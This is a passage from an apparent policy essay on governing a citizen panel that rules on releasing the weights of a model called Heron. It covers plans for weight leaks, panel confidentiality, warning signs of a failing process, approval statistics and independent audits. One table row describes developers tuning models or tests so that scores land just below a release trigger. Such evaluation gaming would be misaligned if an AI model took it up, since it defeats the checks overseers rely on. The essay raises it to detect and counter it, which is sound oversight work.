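Someone might leak Heron's weights during the case or in the second stage of a staged release, when researchers hold copies. Northgate would then have to tell the body and the makers of vulnerable software at once, and hosting sites could remove the copies they found. The body should write this plan before any leak happens, in line with Xiyue's advice on emergencies.

A leak also weakens the case for refusal, since an official release would add less harm once attackers had the weights. But if a leak led automatically to approval, a developer that wanted to publish would have little reason to guard the weights. The body could keep the refusal in place until examiners had established how the leak happened, and could fine Northgate for carelessness if its contract or the law allowed this. Northgate should still be able to publish a safer version quickly if that would help defenders.

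Leaks from the panel are less serious but more likely. A member might reveal the provisional vote, which could move Northgate's share price or bring heavy lobbying before the final weekend. The operator can reduce this risk by collecting provisional ballots in secret and telling members only which arguments need more time. If someone publishes the members' names, the operator should offer the members protection and let any who are under pressure give their place to a reserve.

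### Signs that a process is failing

Ovadya and colleagues provide a Democratic System Card, a questionnaire for judging whether a process is good enough for the power it holds. Its questions include whether members have time to deal with the issues, how easily someone could manipulate the process, and whether outsiders can verify what happened. Several warning signs would be fairly easy to measure in a release body.

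| Warning sign | Possible cause | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many models score 47, 48 or 49 | Developers tune models or tests to avoid the trigger | Repeat the tests without notice |
| Members from one group keep leaving | Pressure, poor facilitation or low pay | Interview those who left |
| Examiners receive the weights late | The developer is running down the clock | Stop the clock until they arrive |
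| Reasons closely follow one side's brief | Biased witnesses or staff drafting | Compare the report with the members' notes |
| Conditions remain "under review" for months | The developer does not intend to comply | Publish the overdue items and go to court |

Verdicts alone are weaker evidence. If an honest panel would refuse one model in five, it would still approve ten in a row about 11% of the time, and twenty in a row about 1% of the time. With only a few cases a year, critics could wait a long time before a run of approvals proved anything. They would find problems sooner by looking at how close cases and dissenting members are treated.

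Loss of political support is another danger. In a study of climate assemblies in France, Ireland and the United Kingdom, the Ecologic Institute (2021) concluded that recommendations have little chance of influencing policy without enough backing from governments and parliaments. A binding contract would protect a release body for a while, but the body would still need new funding and perhaps a court willing to act quickly.

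Organisers seldom invite outsiders to look for these faults. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that 67% of the processes used an anonymous survey of participants, while only 7% had an independent evaluation by a consultancy or civil society group. A survey can miss these faults because members may be satisfied even if the file they received was misleading. A release body should therefore pay an outside team to examine every fifth case, with access to rejected witnesses and withheld evidence. The body should have no power to edit what the team publishes.
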